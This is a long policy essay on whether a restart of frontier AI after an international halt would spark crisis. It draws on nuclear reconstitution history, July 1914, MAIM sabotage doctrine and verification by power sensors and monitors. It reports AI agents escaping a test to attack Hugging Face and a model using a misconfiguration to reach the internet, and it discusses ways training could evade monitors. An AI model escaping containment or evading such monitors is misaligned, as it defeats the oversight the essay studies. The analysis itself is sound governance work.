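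Experience at the American weapons laboratories suggests that rebuilding can take much longer than Schelling's few weeks. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made the plutonium cores, or "pits", of American warheads, closed in 1989, partway through production for the W-88 missile warhead. Los Alamos later had to relearn the work under stricter safety rules. It cast the metal, whereas Rocky Flats had wrought it, and the small difference in strength raised doubts about whether the warhead would still perform. Los Alamos delivered its first new pit in 2003, but the pit did not pass its quality review until 2007. An expert there told Ford that "we could do it after ten years, but it was really hard."

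The United States had similar trouble remaking a classified material called Fogbank. When it set out to recondition the W-76 warhead in 2000, it found that the people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had kept few records and that almost all of these people had retired or left. It did not produce certified Fogbank until 2008, and at first the scientists did not know which change had solved the problem.

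These delays concern refined warheads, built to fit on accurate missiles and meet exacting peacetime standards. Engineers in the 1940s built working bombs with very crude instruments, and a government in a panic might settle for something similar. A government that had planned ahead could rebuild even faster by choosing a simple design and storing finished components separately. The laboratories' experience is a good reason to doubt that a country could rebuild in weeks if it had truly let its weapons program lapse, but it is much weaker evidence about a country that had prepared.

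Getting states to rebuild at the same speed may be harder than getting them to rebuild slowly. Ford expects a "racing race", in which disarmed states compete to become the quickest rebuilders. They would start with unequal capacity. Russia kept remanufacturing its warheads while the United States mostly maintained old ones, so Russia can probably make far more pits a year. Mazarr worried that dictatorships would also decide faster than democracies. An agreement could try to set a common pace, but it would have to cover secret warhead designs and military procedures, and Ford finds it very hard to imagine how that could work.

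Missile defenses could help the slower side by making the violator's first few weapons less useful, but they could also protect the violator from the small force its rival managed to rebuild. The German political scientist Harald Müller has suggested keeping any one country's defenses well below the combined missile strength of all the others. This assumes the others would rearm and act together.

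### Facilities that could survive an attack

A short monopoly matters much less if the violator cannot use it to stop the other side from finishing its own rearmament. Schell therefore insisted that no first strike should be able to destroy a country's capacity to rearm. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz think that deep tunnels could largely solve this problem.

Ford doubts it, because a country would have to protect a whole system and not just a few vaults. To eliminate a nuclear missile on a patrolling submarine, an enemy must find and sink the submarine or destroy the missile. If the warhead is in pieces in one place, the missile is in storage in another and the submarine is tied up at a pier, the enemy can keep the weapon from being used by destroying any part of the system. The armies of 1914 were less fragile, since no single raid could have stopped a million reservists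 from reaching their depots.

Inspection makes this worse, because inspectors who can confirm that every site complies with the rules also know where every site is, as will the governments that read their reports. Mazarr concedes that verification and survivability trade off fairly directly and that it isn't clear anyone can resolve the conflict. Given these difficulties, Ford calls a disarmed world that relied on reconstitution "notably unstable", but he does not reject it, because nuclear technology is spreading anyway and the alternatives may be worse.

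### What rivals would see

A hidden stock would be harder to keep than Schelling's image of the freezer suggests. Bollfrass thought that only the United States and Russia could conceivably hide enough material to stay close to having weapons. A government would also want guards and fences around its plutonium, if only to keep out thieves, and these would attract attention. It would need a team able to turn the metal into working bombs, and the team would have to practice. Each extra person could become a whistle-blower, which was the one risk Schelling took seriously.

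Visible preparations can also be dangerous. Schelling recalled that Cold War strategists had conflicting aims. They wanted preparations in a crisis to go unnoticed, so as not to alarm the enemy, but also to be so visible that the enemy could tell when nobody was making them. Blair took some comfort from the idea that preparations could go unnoticed, because the Soviet Union had apparently raised its nuclear alert levels in several crises without American intelligence noticing. Russia's secret preparations in July 1914 are a less reassuring precedent, because Berlin soon discovered them.

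Even preparations that the agreement allowed could cause alarm. A country that relied on rebuilding its weapons quickly would have to hold drills, and Ford points out that inspectors would have to tell a drill from actual rearmament. If a drill took place during a tense week, a rival might mistake it for the start of rearmament and begin rearming too.

Governments may also be reluctant to acknowledge a violation. David Kay, a former weapons inspector, observed that leaders tend to explain away violations when admitting them would force a painful choice. He cited Allied inspectors who ignored German breaches of the Treaty of Versailles between the wars. In a disarmed world, confirming a violation might mean restarting the nuclear arms race, so leaders would be strongly tempted to ask for more evidence. Each day they delay adds to *D*, however early the inspectors reported.

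## Two views of what restarting frontier AI would set off

People who write about AI disagree on whether a government that discovered a rival had restarted frontier AI would put off a decision in this way or act at once. Some expect it to treat the restart as a bid for dominance and either attack the project or join the race. Others doubt that a restart would cause a crisis, because training a model hurts nobody by itself and may never produce anything decisive.

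Nobody appears to have compared July 1914 with an AI restart in any detail. A comparison has to combine histories of 1914 with writing about today's AI race. Most of that writing doesn't discuss an agreement to halt frontier AI, so any conclusions drawn from it about a restart are largely inference.

### Sabotage as the answer to a bid for dominance

The best-known prediction of an attack is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed it. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then led the company Scale AI. The name imitates mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other in reply. Under MAIM, a state that tries to get superintelligence for itself alone should expect its rivals to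 sabotage the project. A state that expects this has little reason to start.

A rival would have two reasons to interfere. The state running the project might use superintelligence to dominate everyone else, or it might lose control of the AI, with disastrous results for its neighbors too. The rival doesn't have to decide which is more likely, because both threaten its survival. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats this as a forecast of what great powers will do, and Hendrycks and his co-authors likewise call MAIM the default.

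*Superintelligence Strategy* lists the steps a rival might take, from the quietest to the most violent. Spies would first find out how the project works. Insiders could then tamper with the model's weights (its internal numbers), the training data or the chip factories, while hackers could sabotage the training so that the finished AI performed worse than its makers expected. The precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment program. If quiet methods failed, a rival could openly use cyberattacks to shut down the chips' cooling or nearby power plants. It could then bomb the data centers, though Hendrycks and his co-authors think this would probably be unnecessary. In the worst case, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

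A worried government would have far more choices than Russia's ministers had in July 1914. But every step after spying would be an attack on another country, whereas the shore batteries in Schelling's thought experiment protected their owner without hurting anyone.

Waiting is also riskier under MAIM than under MAD. A country with missile submarines can wait for proof, but one that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival finishes, and has to judge from incomplete evidence when ordinary AI work has become a bid for dominance. So while MAD can make a crisis more stable, MAIM may make it less stable as a project nears completion.

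Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that a halt would work as an alternative. They call a moratorium without verification toothless and mutual disarmament "unstable". The MIRI draft provides for verification, but its last resort against a state building superintelligence is also a cyber or military operation. A state that broke the agreement could face much the same attack as one that had never signed.

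### The incentive to strike data centers early

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) explain why a rival would want to act before the project succeeded. They oppose an American race to superintelligence, but for the sake of argument they accept its supporters' assumption that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, including a way to overcome other countries' nuclear deterrents. If that assumption is true, the rival has to attack before the superintelligence exists, because afterwards it could no longer deter the owner.

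The rival would know that an all-out attack on a nuclear power might bring ruin. Katzke and Futerman think the rival might still try a limited attack, with hackers, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons, because it might prefer some risk of escalation to a permanent loss of security. Non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, since leaders would expect a milder response.

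They name three conditions under which a state might race without much danger of war: its rivals don't realize what superintelligence could do, it keeps the project secret, or its rivals think they can win. After a deep restraint agreement, rivals could hardly be unaware of the danger, since they would have signed a treaty about it, and inspectors would try to rule out secret projects. Rivals might still think they could win if all sides had kept their chips, but then a race would be likely.

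Data centers are also hard to protect. According to *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, which defends this kind of deterrence, rivals could easily find and hit them, and many researchers at American laboratories have family in rival countries. A government could bury its data centers, but that would be expensive and take years, and a rival could attack during construction. Trying to protect them might therefore bring the attack forward, just as Belgium's partial call-up gave German officers a reason to hurry.

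How soon a rival felt it had to act would depend on how fast it thought AI was advancing. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five essays that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned on the race toward AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In one, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns that a state might feel an overwhelming need to strike first, "even with incomplete information", if it thought a rival was close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent. Cold War leaders had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction, but the balance in AI could change within weeks or months.

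Brundage calls such an attack preemptive. Strictly speaking, an attack on a capability that the rival has not yet built would be preventive, but very fast progress would blur the difference. He also distinguishes preemptive war from threatening force to uphold an agreement. Such a threat is aimed at a state that has demonstrably broken the rules, whereas preemptive war, as he describes it, arises partly because there are no rules. An agreement could therefore make an attack on a restart more predictable, and perhaps easier to justify, without making it less likely.

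### A return to racing

A rival might respond to a restart with a restart of its own. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on AI chips with built-in ways to enforce agreements, includes a simple model of this. In the model, two blocs are in a race that could end in disaster for both, such as a great-power war or a loss of control over AI. An agreement lowers that risk. A bloc that defects restarts the race with a better chance of winning, but both blocs lose the added safety.

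An example with invented numbers shows when a government would gain by breaking the agreement. Suppose the government values winning the race at 100, losing it at 0 and keeping the agreement at 50, and thinks a race has a 20 percent chance of ending in disaster.

- If it counts a disaster as a loss of 50, it gains by defecting only if its chance of winning a race that avoids disaster is above 75 percent.
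- If it counts a disaster as a loss of 150, even certain victory would leave it no better off than the agreement did.

Governments that take the danger lightly are therefore the most likely to defect. If a government fears the disaster but thinks its rival doesn't, it has a reason to prepare for a race it would rather avoid.

The new race might also be worse than the one the agreement ended. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates that if compute keeps growing during a pause, a secret project can reach the old frontier sooner. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that a race would leave less time to calm crises and negotiate. The two governments would need that time to repair their agreement.

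Some writers expect a state that is falling behind to preempt its rival by using its own AI before it is safe. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that the winner could keep its monopoly almost indefinitely, so each side would rather launch an unfinished AGI than let the other launch first. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), verification would ease the early stages of the race but could set off a sprint near the end, once the slower side learned how close its rival was. The proposed remedy is for the rivals to share the prize.

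This makes sense only if an unfinished AGI could already protect its owner or cripple the rival. If it couldn't, the state would repeat Russia's mistake of invading East Prussia before its army was ready.

### Why a restart might not cause a crisis

An army can attack the day it finishes mobilizing, but most military uses of a newly trained model would need much more work. In this respect, training is closer to building an arms factory than to loading troop trains. But calling up reservists hurt nobody either. German generals feared what the Russian army could do in two weeks, and a rival would fear what the model could do later. The distinction between training a model and attacking with it matters only if the work in between takes a long time.

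Training would also be easier to stop than a mobilization. Halting a mobilization partway can leave troops ahead of their supplies, but engineers save copies of a model at intervals, so they can stop training, return the chips to serving customers and resume months later without losing much. A government that stopped would still worry that its rival had secretly continued, and its own halt would do little to reassure the rival because it could resume so easily. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes schemes that would give the rival more control, in which the signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can stop development by withholding them.

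Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, argues instead in her essay that the riskiest time is the long period before AGI, when governments don't know how far their rivals have got. She would shorten it by developing AI quickly and openly. By her reasoning, a halt could prolong this period, though inspectors could also provide some of the openness she wants. An announced restart that both sides could monitor should worry her less than one that a rival only suspected. Brundage, by contrast, thinks haste is itself a danger, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety.

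### Whether a lead would decide anything

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that AGI would not let its owner conquer or easily coerce a country with nuclear weapons, which challenges the assumption that makes a restart look so urgent. Such a country can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its bombs make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares great-power war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength matter most. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome may win.

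To change this, AGI would have to let its owner destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike or stop practically all of them from arriving. The strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores at nearly the same time, in an operation with thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse. A country that felt threatened could add decoys or choose its moves at random. If the AGI's owner had a perfect missile shield, the threatened country could smuggle bombs in. Even a brilliant AI-designed weapon would need factories, trained users and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with one another.

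Fearon also guesses that better surveillance and targeting would help defenders more than attackers, who still have to cross open ground. European generals believed the opposite before 1914. If governments came to share Fearon's view, they would estimate a much lower *b*, the loss from being late in the earlier worked example, and would have less reason to act on a suspicion.

*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* concedes that undermining MAD is "a high bar", but describes several "superweapons" that might clear it. Fearon's general answer is that if people may imagine any power physics allows, they can invent endless threats and no policy could protect against them. That's fair, but it doesn't address the fear that an AI might escape its makers' control. Fearon says he has no considered view on that, and it isn't obvious that a nuclear arsenal would deter such an AI. A government convinced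 of that danger would have a reason to stop a restart even if it agreed with the rest of his essay.

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer a different reason for calm. They expect the United States and China to reach major AI milestones at about the same time. They also expect whichever country is ahead to be unsure how large its lead is or how long it will last, and so to be less tempted to try anything dramatic. They base this on an industry in which companies publicize their advances and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek stay close to American ones. But in a breakout, the cheating state would work in secret while its rivals stood still, so its lead could grow until somebody noticed.

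Karl Mueller, who studies deterrence at RAND, thinks leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than what it can really do. He writes that the race would cause a war only if leaders had a motive to attack and also decided that attacking was a good idea. He expects fear of the consequences to prevent most large attacks. Beijing might not want to stop an American project if it thought it could copy the results and use them better. But Mueller notes that Japan went to war with the United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and he finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race would feel the same. In 1918, Bethmann gave a similar reason for having accepted war in 1914. Mueller therefore advises whoever is ahead not to oversell what AGI can do.

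### Quiet sabotage and open attack

Fear of nuclear retaliation deters missile strikes best, but a rival would probably begin with something smaller, such as corrupting training data. A government can credibly threaten to retaliate for missiles because it would know who fired them, but it might never learn who corrupted its data. Mueller adds that a country losing the race might accept equal damage to its own AI industry in return, because it would see the exchange as favorable.

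The earlier formula shows how much the method of attack matters. Here, the government loses *a* if it attacks a rival that was doing nothing threatening, *c* if it attacks a rival that was bidding for dominance, and *b* if it waits while the rival makes its bid. The threshold of suspicion is still *a* / (*a* + *b* − *c*), and the numbers are again invented.

| Method of attack | Threshold if a lead decides little (*b* = 100) | Threshold if a lead decides everything (*b* = 400) |
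|---|---|---|
| Quiet sabotage (*a* = 5, *c* = 20) | 6% | 1% |
| Missile strike (*a* = 300, *c* = 320) | Never worth it | 79% |

On these numbers, a government that agreed with Fearon would never bomb a nuclear power's data centers, but it would sabotage them if it saw a 6 percent chance of a restart. Even a government that thought a lead in AI would decide everything would want to be fairly sure before it fired missiles. Fearon's argument is therefore a much better reason to doubt that a restart would lead to open war than to doubt that it would lead to sabotage.

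The low thresholds depend on the sabotage working and staying secret. If the victim identified the country responsible, it might take the sabotage for the start of a larger attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that the two leading AI countries both have nuclear weapons, and that leaders handling huge streams of AI-generated data under time pressure could easily miscalculate.

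Mueller thinks the size and variety of the American AI industry make it difficult to attack effectively. A restraint agreement could remove some of that protection, because under Plan A's audits each government would know where to aim. Ford described the same problem for nuclear facilities.

### Whether AI has an equivalent of Liège

Germany's mobilization plan included an attack on Liège within days. No part of training a model requires harm to another country, and training doesn't fail if the government pauses to negotiate.

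However, a government that expected sabotage might plan to begin its restart with an attack to disable the rival's data centers or its means of sabotage. Mueller includes such attacks among the ways a state could protect its AI, and warns that they could trigger a major war. Almost nobody outside the German general staff knew of the plan to attack Liège, and a plan to attack during a restart would also be secret, so the lack of public evidence for one is only weak evidence that none exists.

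The closest parallel to July 1914 may be in the sabotage plans of the state that responds to the restart. Saboteurs usually arrange their access in advance, for example through a hidden flaw in the cooling software or an engineer willing to help. They may lose that access soon after a restart begins, because the project's managers are likely to replace equipment, vet their staff and cut the data centers off from outside networks, much as the Belgians would have used an extra week to strengthen Liège. Intelligence officers might then tell their president that the plan would work now or not at all. The president might be hearing of it for the first time, as Bethmann first heard of the plan to seize Liège on 31 July.

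The pressure this created would depend on the alternatives. Moltke had no other current plan. A country that could no longer sabotage one data center could look for a way into another, impose sanctions or restart its own training. It would have most reason to hurry if sabotage were the only option it had prepared.

Automation could tie preparation to attack more tightly than railway timetables did in 1914. Brundage describes a "flash war" in which automated systems on both sides react to each other before people can intervene. If a government let such systems launch cyberattacks in response to signs of a restart, its leaders would lose the chance to change their minds, which the Tsar still had on the evening of 29 July.

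### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement depends on two questions of fact. One is what a rival would see. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and stand apart from the rest of the economy, so states could verify its absence. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. In their view, its military and civilian uses look almost identical, and inspectors who got close enough to tell them apart would learn too many other secrets. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, objects that MAIM requires states to watch one another's progress, and that this is harder than its proponents admit. The two sides are partly discussing different things, since a huge training run may be easier to recognize than a military use of an existing model.

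The risk also depends on how long the rival would have to respond. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, while Kreps thought full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Mueller expects more than a few years to pass between the arrival of AGI and its wide use in armed forces. If he is right, a government could spend months checking an ambiguous report and lose little. If the interval is a few weeks, the government might have to choose between sabotage and a race before its inspectors reached a conclusion.

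## What a rival would see at each step of an AI restart

Restarting frontier AI would not require a public announcement, as calling up a million reservists did in 1914. Under a halt like the one MIRI proposes, the chips would already be running existing models for customers, and many of the engineers would still work for the same companies. Most of a restart would happen indoors, with no change visible from the road.

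The table lists the main steps in a plausible order for a government that begins quietly. A government that broke the agreement openly would probably shut out the inspectors first. The times are rough estimates and assume that the equipment works and the staff remember how to use it.

| Step | Time needed (estimate) | What a rival could see | Innocent explanations | How easy to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
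| Reassigning researchers | Days to weeks | Little, except through informants or a drop in publications | Safety work, a new product | Easy |
| Restoring stored models | Hours to days | Almost nothing from outside | Safety research, serving an older model | Easy, but copies may remain |
| Moving chips from inference to training | Hours to days | A change in power use, slower service for customers | Maintenance, low demand, large batch jobs | Easy |
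| Linking clusters | Days if the cables exist, months if not | New network equipment, if inspectors or cameras are inside | Repairs, more capacity for permitted services | Moderate |
| Restricting inspectors | Hours | The restriction itself, at once | Fear of spying, an accident on site | Easy, but the gap in the record remains |
| Starting the run | Minutes to hours | A training rhythm in the power supply, if meters still work | A permitted small run, batch jobs | Easy to stop, but the progress remains |
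| Adding chips and sites | Months to years | Construction, power lines, chip orders | Commercial growth | Slow and expensive |

A rival would learn of the earliest steps mainly from what staff say and do. Engineers might leave safety work for a project they won't discuss, or a team might stop publishing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey of verification methods, predicts that whistleblower programs and staff interviews will work well. Restoring a stored model gives outsiders even less to notice, because an operator only copies files from an archive onto working machines. The restoration is also hard to undo convincingly, since nobody can prove that no copy remains.

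A government could begin by moving a small and possibly legal share of its country's chips to training. It might say that it needed a few clusters for an approved project, just as Russia said that its partial mobilization concerned only Austria-Hungary. A rival could not tell from the first clusters how many more would follow.

Linking clusters is probably the most revealing of the indoor steps. Chips training one large model together must constantly exchange corrections to it, whereas chips used to answer customers send out little more than text. If an agreement had kept the chips in small, separate groups, a government would need to add fast connections between them before it could train a large model, and inspectors would have good reason to ask what the new cables were for.

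Shutting out the inspectors would be the closest equivalent to Russia's red mobilization posters, but it also has an innocent explanation. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that inspectors who check a training run may also learn how quickly a state can mobilize its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. A government that thought its rival was preparing an attack might shut inspectors out to protect those secrets. The rival would then lose its best source of evidence just when it most wanted to know what was happening at those sites.

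New data centers are the easiest sign to see, and satellites could photograph them for months before they opened. But a government that had kept its old chips could train a powerful model without building a new data center, so a rival that waited to see construction might respond too late.

### How long the training run would take

Suppose a government has a million H100-equivalents and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its peak. Together they perform 4 × 10^20 a second. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would then take

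(5 × 10^26) / (4 × 10^20) = 1,250,000 seconds, or about 14.5 days.

With 100,000 chips, the run would take about 145 days. It is 500 times larger than the smallest run that MIRI's draft prohibits outright, and on a million chips it would pass that limit after 42 minutes. A government in a hurry would probably continue training a stored model instead of starting again. The draft's limit for that is lower, at 10^23 FLOP, and a million chips would reach it in just over four minutes.

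The calculation covers only the arithmetic. It leaves out the time to move the chips and connect them, and it assumes that a million chips can work on one model without losing more speed. Chips and cables fail during large runs, and engineers have to go back to the last saved copy. Engineers also run smaller experiments beforehand to choose the data and settings, and do more training afterwards to make the raw model useful. Each of these would give a rival more time.

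Other omitted factors work against the rival because they could make a restart faster. A stored model gives the government a head start, and any better training methods that researchers found during the halt would reduce the computation it needed. Daley adds that some models gain new abilities when they run for longer on each problem, which requires no new training run. A restart could therefore take more or less than 14.5 days. The figure does show that, once everything is in place, the training itself could take less time than Austria-Hungary needed to get its army ready in 1914.

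### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its frontier training twice in 2026 and had resumed it by October, while Anthropic postponed its next large run and had not started it by early December. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wrote in August that it had immediately paused some uses of its frontier models in its research clusters. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and the training software rewards success.

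The halt was only partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying its largest planned run remained on hold while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards. Meanwhile, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company moved resources toward safety.

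In September OpenAI paused again, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that it announced the restart on 23 October. Anyone who relied on its public statements learned of the restart 22 days late, about a week after a 14.5-day run started on 1 October would have finished.

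OpenAI had not promised any rival an earlier announcement, but a treaty would presumably require one. The 11 days are also weak evidence of how long a restart would take after a long halt. OpenAI spent them finding and repairing weaknesses, so the technical work of resuming may have taken much less time. Its engineers had not left and its software was up to date. After a ten-year halt, a laboratory might have as much trouble as the Americans had remaking Fogbank.

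Stopping can be even faster. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a Russian-language report from November, describes a central system that checks whether each research job still has permission to run. Once someone decides to stop a job, the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If the system fails, frontier models in research also stop. A government with a similar system could halt a restart in under a minute if its rival protested. The rival would still have to trust the government's claim that it had stopped, because the government would control both the switch and the records.

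On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next flagship model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller-scale research continued. The delay was still in force when the report appeared on 3 December, and Amodei said he would extend it if he was not satisfied with the security work by January.

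An outsider could easily misread these measures. Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated clusters to make them harder to steal, and OpenAI has cut its research models off from the internet so that they cannot escape. A government hiding a breakout would also have reason to isolate its clusters, and from outside its clusters might look the same as the companies'. If Anthropic's engineers return to their old jobs in January, a rival would see what it would look for at the start of a restart.

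### Telling training from inference

Training and inference use the same chips and much the same arithmetic. Inference only needs a forward pass, in which a question goes in and an answer comes out. A training step adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change the model's internal numbers, and an update, which changes them. In a large training run, thousands of chips must also share results at every step. Most verification methods rely on detecting one of these differences.

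The methods that inspectors could use today are also the most disruptive. Inspectors could switch off the chips and check that no power reaches them. Scher and colleagues at MIRI would require this wherever other methods gave too little assurance, but a shutdown would stop permitted services as well as prohibited training. Inspectors could instead read the code running on the chips, but they would then see some of a company's or government's most valuable secrets.

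Scher and Thiergart think limits on communication are a promising compromise. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Answers to customers would fit through the slow connection, but the corrections that chips exchange in a large training run would not. Operators could probably set this up with existing equipment. The limits might block permitted services that produce images or video, and they would work less well if researchers found ways to train with less communication.

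Researchers have made more progress with measurements of electric power. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip was training one of 17 models, running one, or doing work unrelated to AI. Their software identified which of the three the chip was doing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The update at the end of a training step was especially easy to recognize. An operator could forge the chip's own reports of its power use. An outside sensor avoids that problem, but someone has to install and guard it.

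A power meter on the supply to a whole site would need much less access. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method based on the rhythm of a large training run, in which the chips all draw more power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. In simulations, the method caught at least 96 percent of training runs that nobody was trying to hide, and wrongly flagged 1 percent of five-minute recordings that contained no large training run. Operators could sometimes hide a run, but usually only by giving up a considerable amount of computing.

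They had no measurements from a real data center, because operators keep them private. Their method also detects a regular rhythm, which isn't unique to training. Bulk jobs that run an existing model on a large batch of documents can have a similar rhythm, as can servers that only read customers' prompts.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reverses the approach. Inspectors record a chip's electric current while it does permitted work, and software later flags any current that looks different. On one chip running a small model, the software caught all 188 episodes of training mixed in with ordinary work, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

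The result depends on complete and honest recordings. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip, the monitor sounded an alarm almost the whole time the chip was idle. A company that launched a new service before the inspectors had recorded it could set off the monitor without doing anything wrong. If the recordings are corrupt, the monitor can miss training without any sign that it has failed.

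Both single-chip studies tested further training of existing models on fixed data. In reinforcement learning, which OpenAI paused and resumed, chips spend much of their time running the model to produce attempts. That part is inference, so this kind of training may be harder to recognize from power sensors.

Other methods are less developed. Inspectors could re-run a sample of a data center's declared work and check that the results match, but they would need a second data center that both governments trusted with their secrets. Engineers could also seal a small guard processor next to each AI chip, in a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought one version of this processor could be ready in less than two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rates such processors, and cryptographic proofs of how a model was trained,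 as "requires R&D".

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a data center and the outside world, but so far offers only a schematic design. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) would combine several controls, including chips whose licenses a regulator must keep renewing. They acknowledge that not all the controls are ready to deploy.

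If governments signed an agreement now, they would have to rely mostly on inspectors, slow connections and power switches. The power sensors look promising, but nobody has shown that they work across a real data center owned by a hostile government.

### What states can observe without an agreement

A state without inspectors in its rival's data centers has to rely on satellites, spies and public information. Arnold argues that these sources are too weak to support MAIM, under which states would sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence. Counting chips and data centers may be a poor way to judge how close a project is to success. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it needed far less money and equipment than they expected. A state that had counted DeepSeek's chips would have missed the improvements in its methods.

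A sudden burst of progress would make this worse, because a laboratory could finish before foreign analysts understood what they had seen. The work is also spread over at least a dozen American laboratories and several in Europe, many with more than one site. Arnold thinks Chinese spies have the easier job, since American laboratories have poor security and Chinese ones have close ties to a secretive state. Spying can itself raise tension, because an agent who measures a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

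Arnold expects both false alarms and missed threats. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and respond by sabotaging what turned out to be a national cloud computing program. It might also miss a new model design and do nothing while China took a decisive lead.

A deep restraint agreement would reduce some of these problems. Without one, a state has to judge how close a rival is to superintelligence when many large training runs are under way and all of them are legal. During a halt, it only has to find out whether a large run is taking place. The governments would also have a list of chips and sites, and inspectors could openly do some of what spies would otherwise do in secret. But power meters can't detect better training methods, so the DeepSeek problem would remain. And if a government expelled the inspectors, its rival would have to rely on satellites and spies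 again in the middle of a crisis.

### What an alarm would mean

Even a good monitor will sometimes mistake an innocent change for a breakout. Suppose it watches for shifts, in which an operator moves many chips to a different kind of work. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that it catches 90 percent of breakouts and wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent shifts, and that 1 percent of shifts in an ordinary week are breakouts.

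Out of 1,000 shifts, 10 would then be breakouts, and the monitor would catch 9 of them. It would also flag about 50 of the other 990 shifts. Only 9 of the roughly 59 alarms would be real, so the chance that any given alarm was a breakout would be about 15 percent.

In a crisis, the government might think that 10 percent of shifts were breakouts, or 100 out of every 1,000. The monitor would catch 90 of those 100 and wrongly flag 45 of the other 900, so the same alarm would mean a 67 percent chance of a breakout. The last two rows of the table add a second check that has the same error rates as the monitor but errs independently of it.

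| Evidence | Chance of a breakout in an ordinary week | Chance of a breakout in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1% | 10% |
| The monitor stays silent | 0.1% | 1% |
| The monitor raises an alarm | 15% | 67% |
| An alarm, and the other check confirms it | 77% | 97% |
| An alarm, but the other check finds nothing | 2% | 17% |

In the earlier example of preemption, a government that expected to lose heavily by being late should move once its suspicion passed 33 percent. An alarm in an ordinary week would leave its suspicion well below that level, but the same alarm in a crisis would raise it well above, even if the rival's chips were doing the same work in both cases. A mild crisis is enough, because an alarm pushes suspicion past the threshold once the government thinks that about 3 percent of shifts are breakouts.

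The government may be right to be more suspicious in a crisis, if that is when states are most likely to cheat. But innocent shifts may also look more alarming then. For example, intelligence agencies might run huge batches of satellite images through existing models and set off meters meant to detect the rhythm of training. If the monitor wrongly flagged 20 percent of innocent shifts instead of 5 percent, an alarm in the crisis would mean a 33 percent chance of a breakout, which would leave the government at the threshold. Officials who used the monitor's peacetime error rate would put the chance twice as high.

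The earlier threshold for quiet sabotage was only 6 percent, even for a government that thinks a lead in AI decides little, so an alarm in an ordinary week would be enough to reach that threshold.

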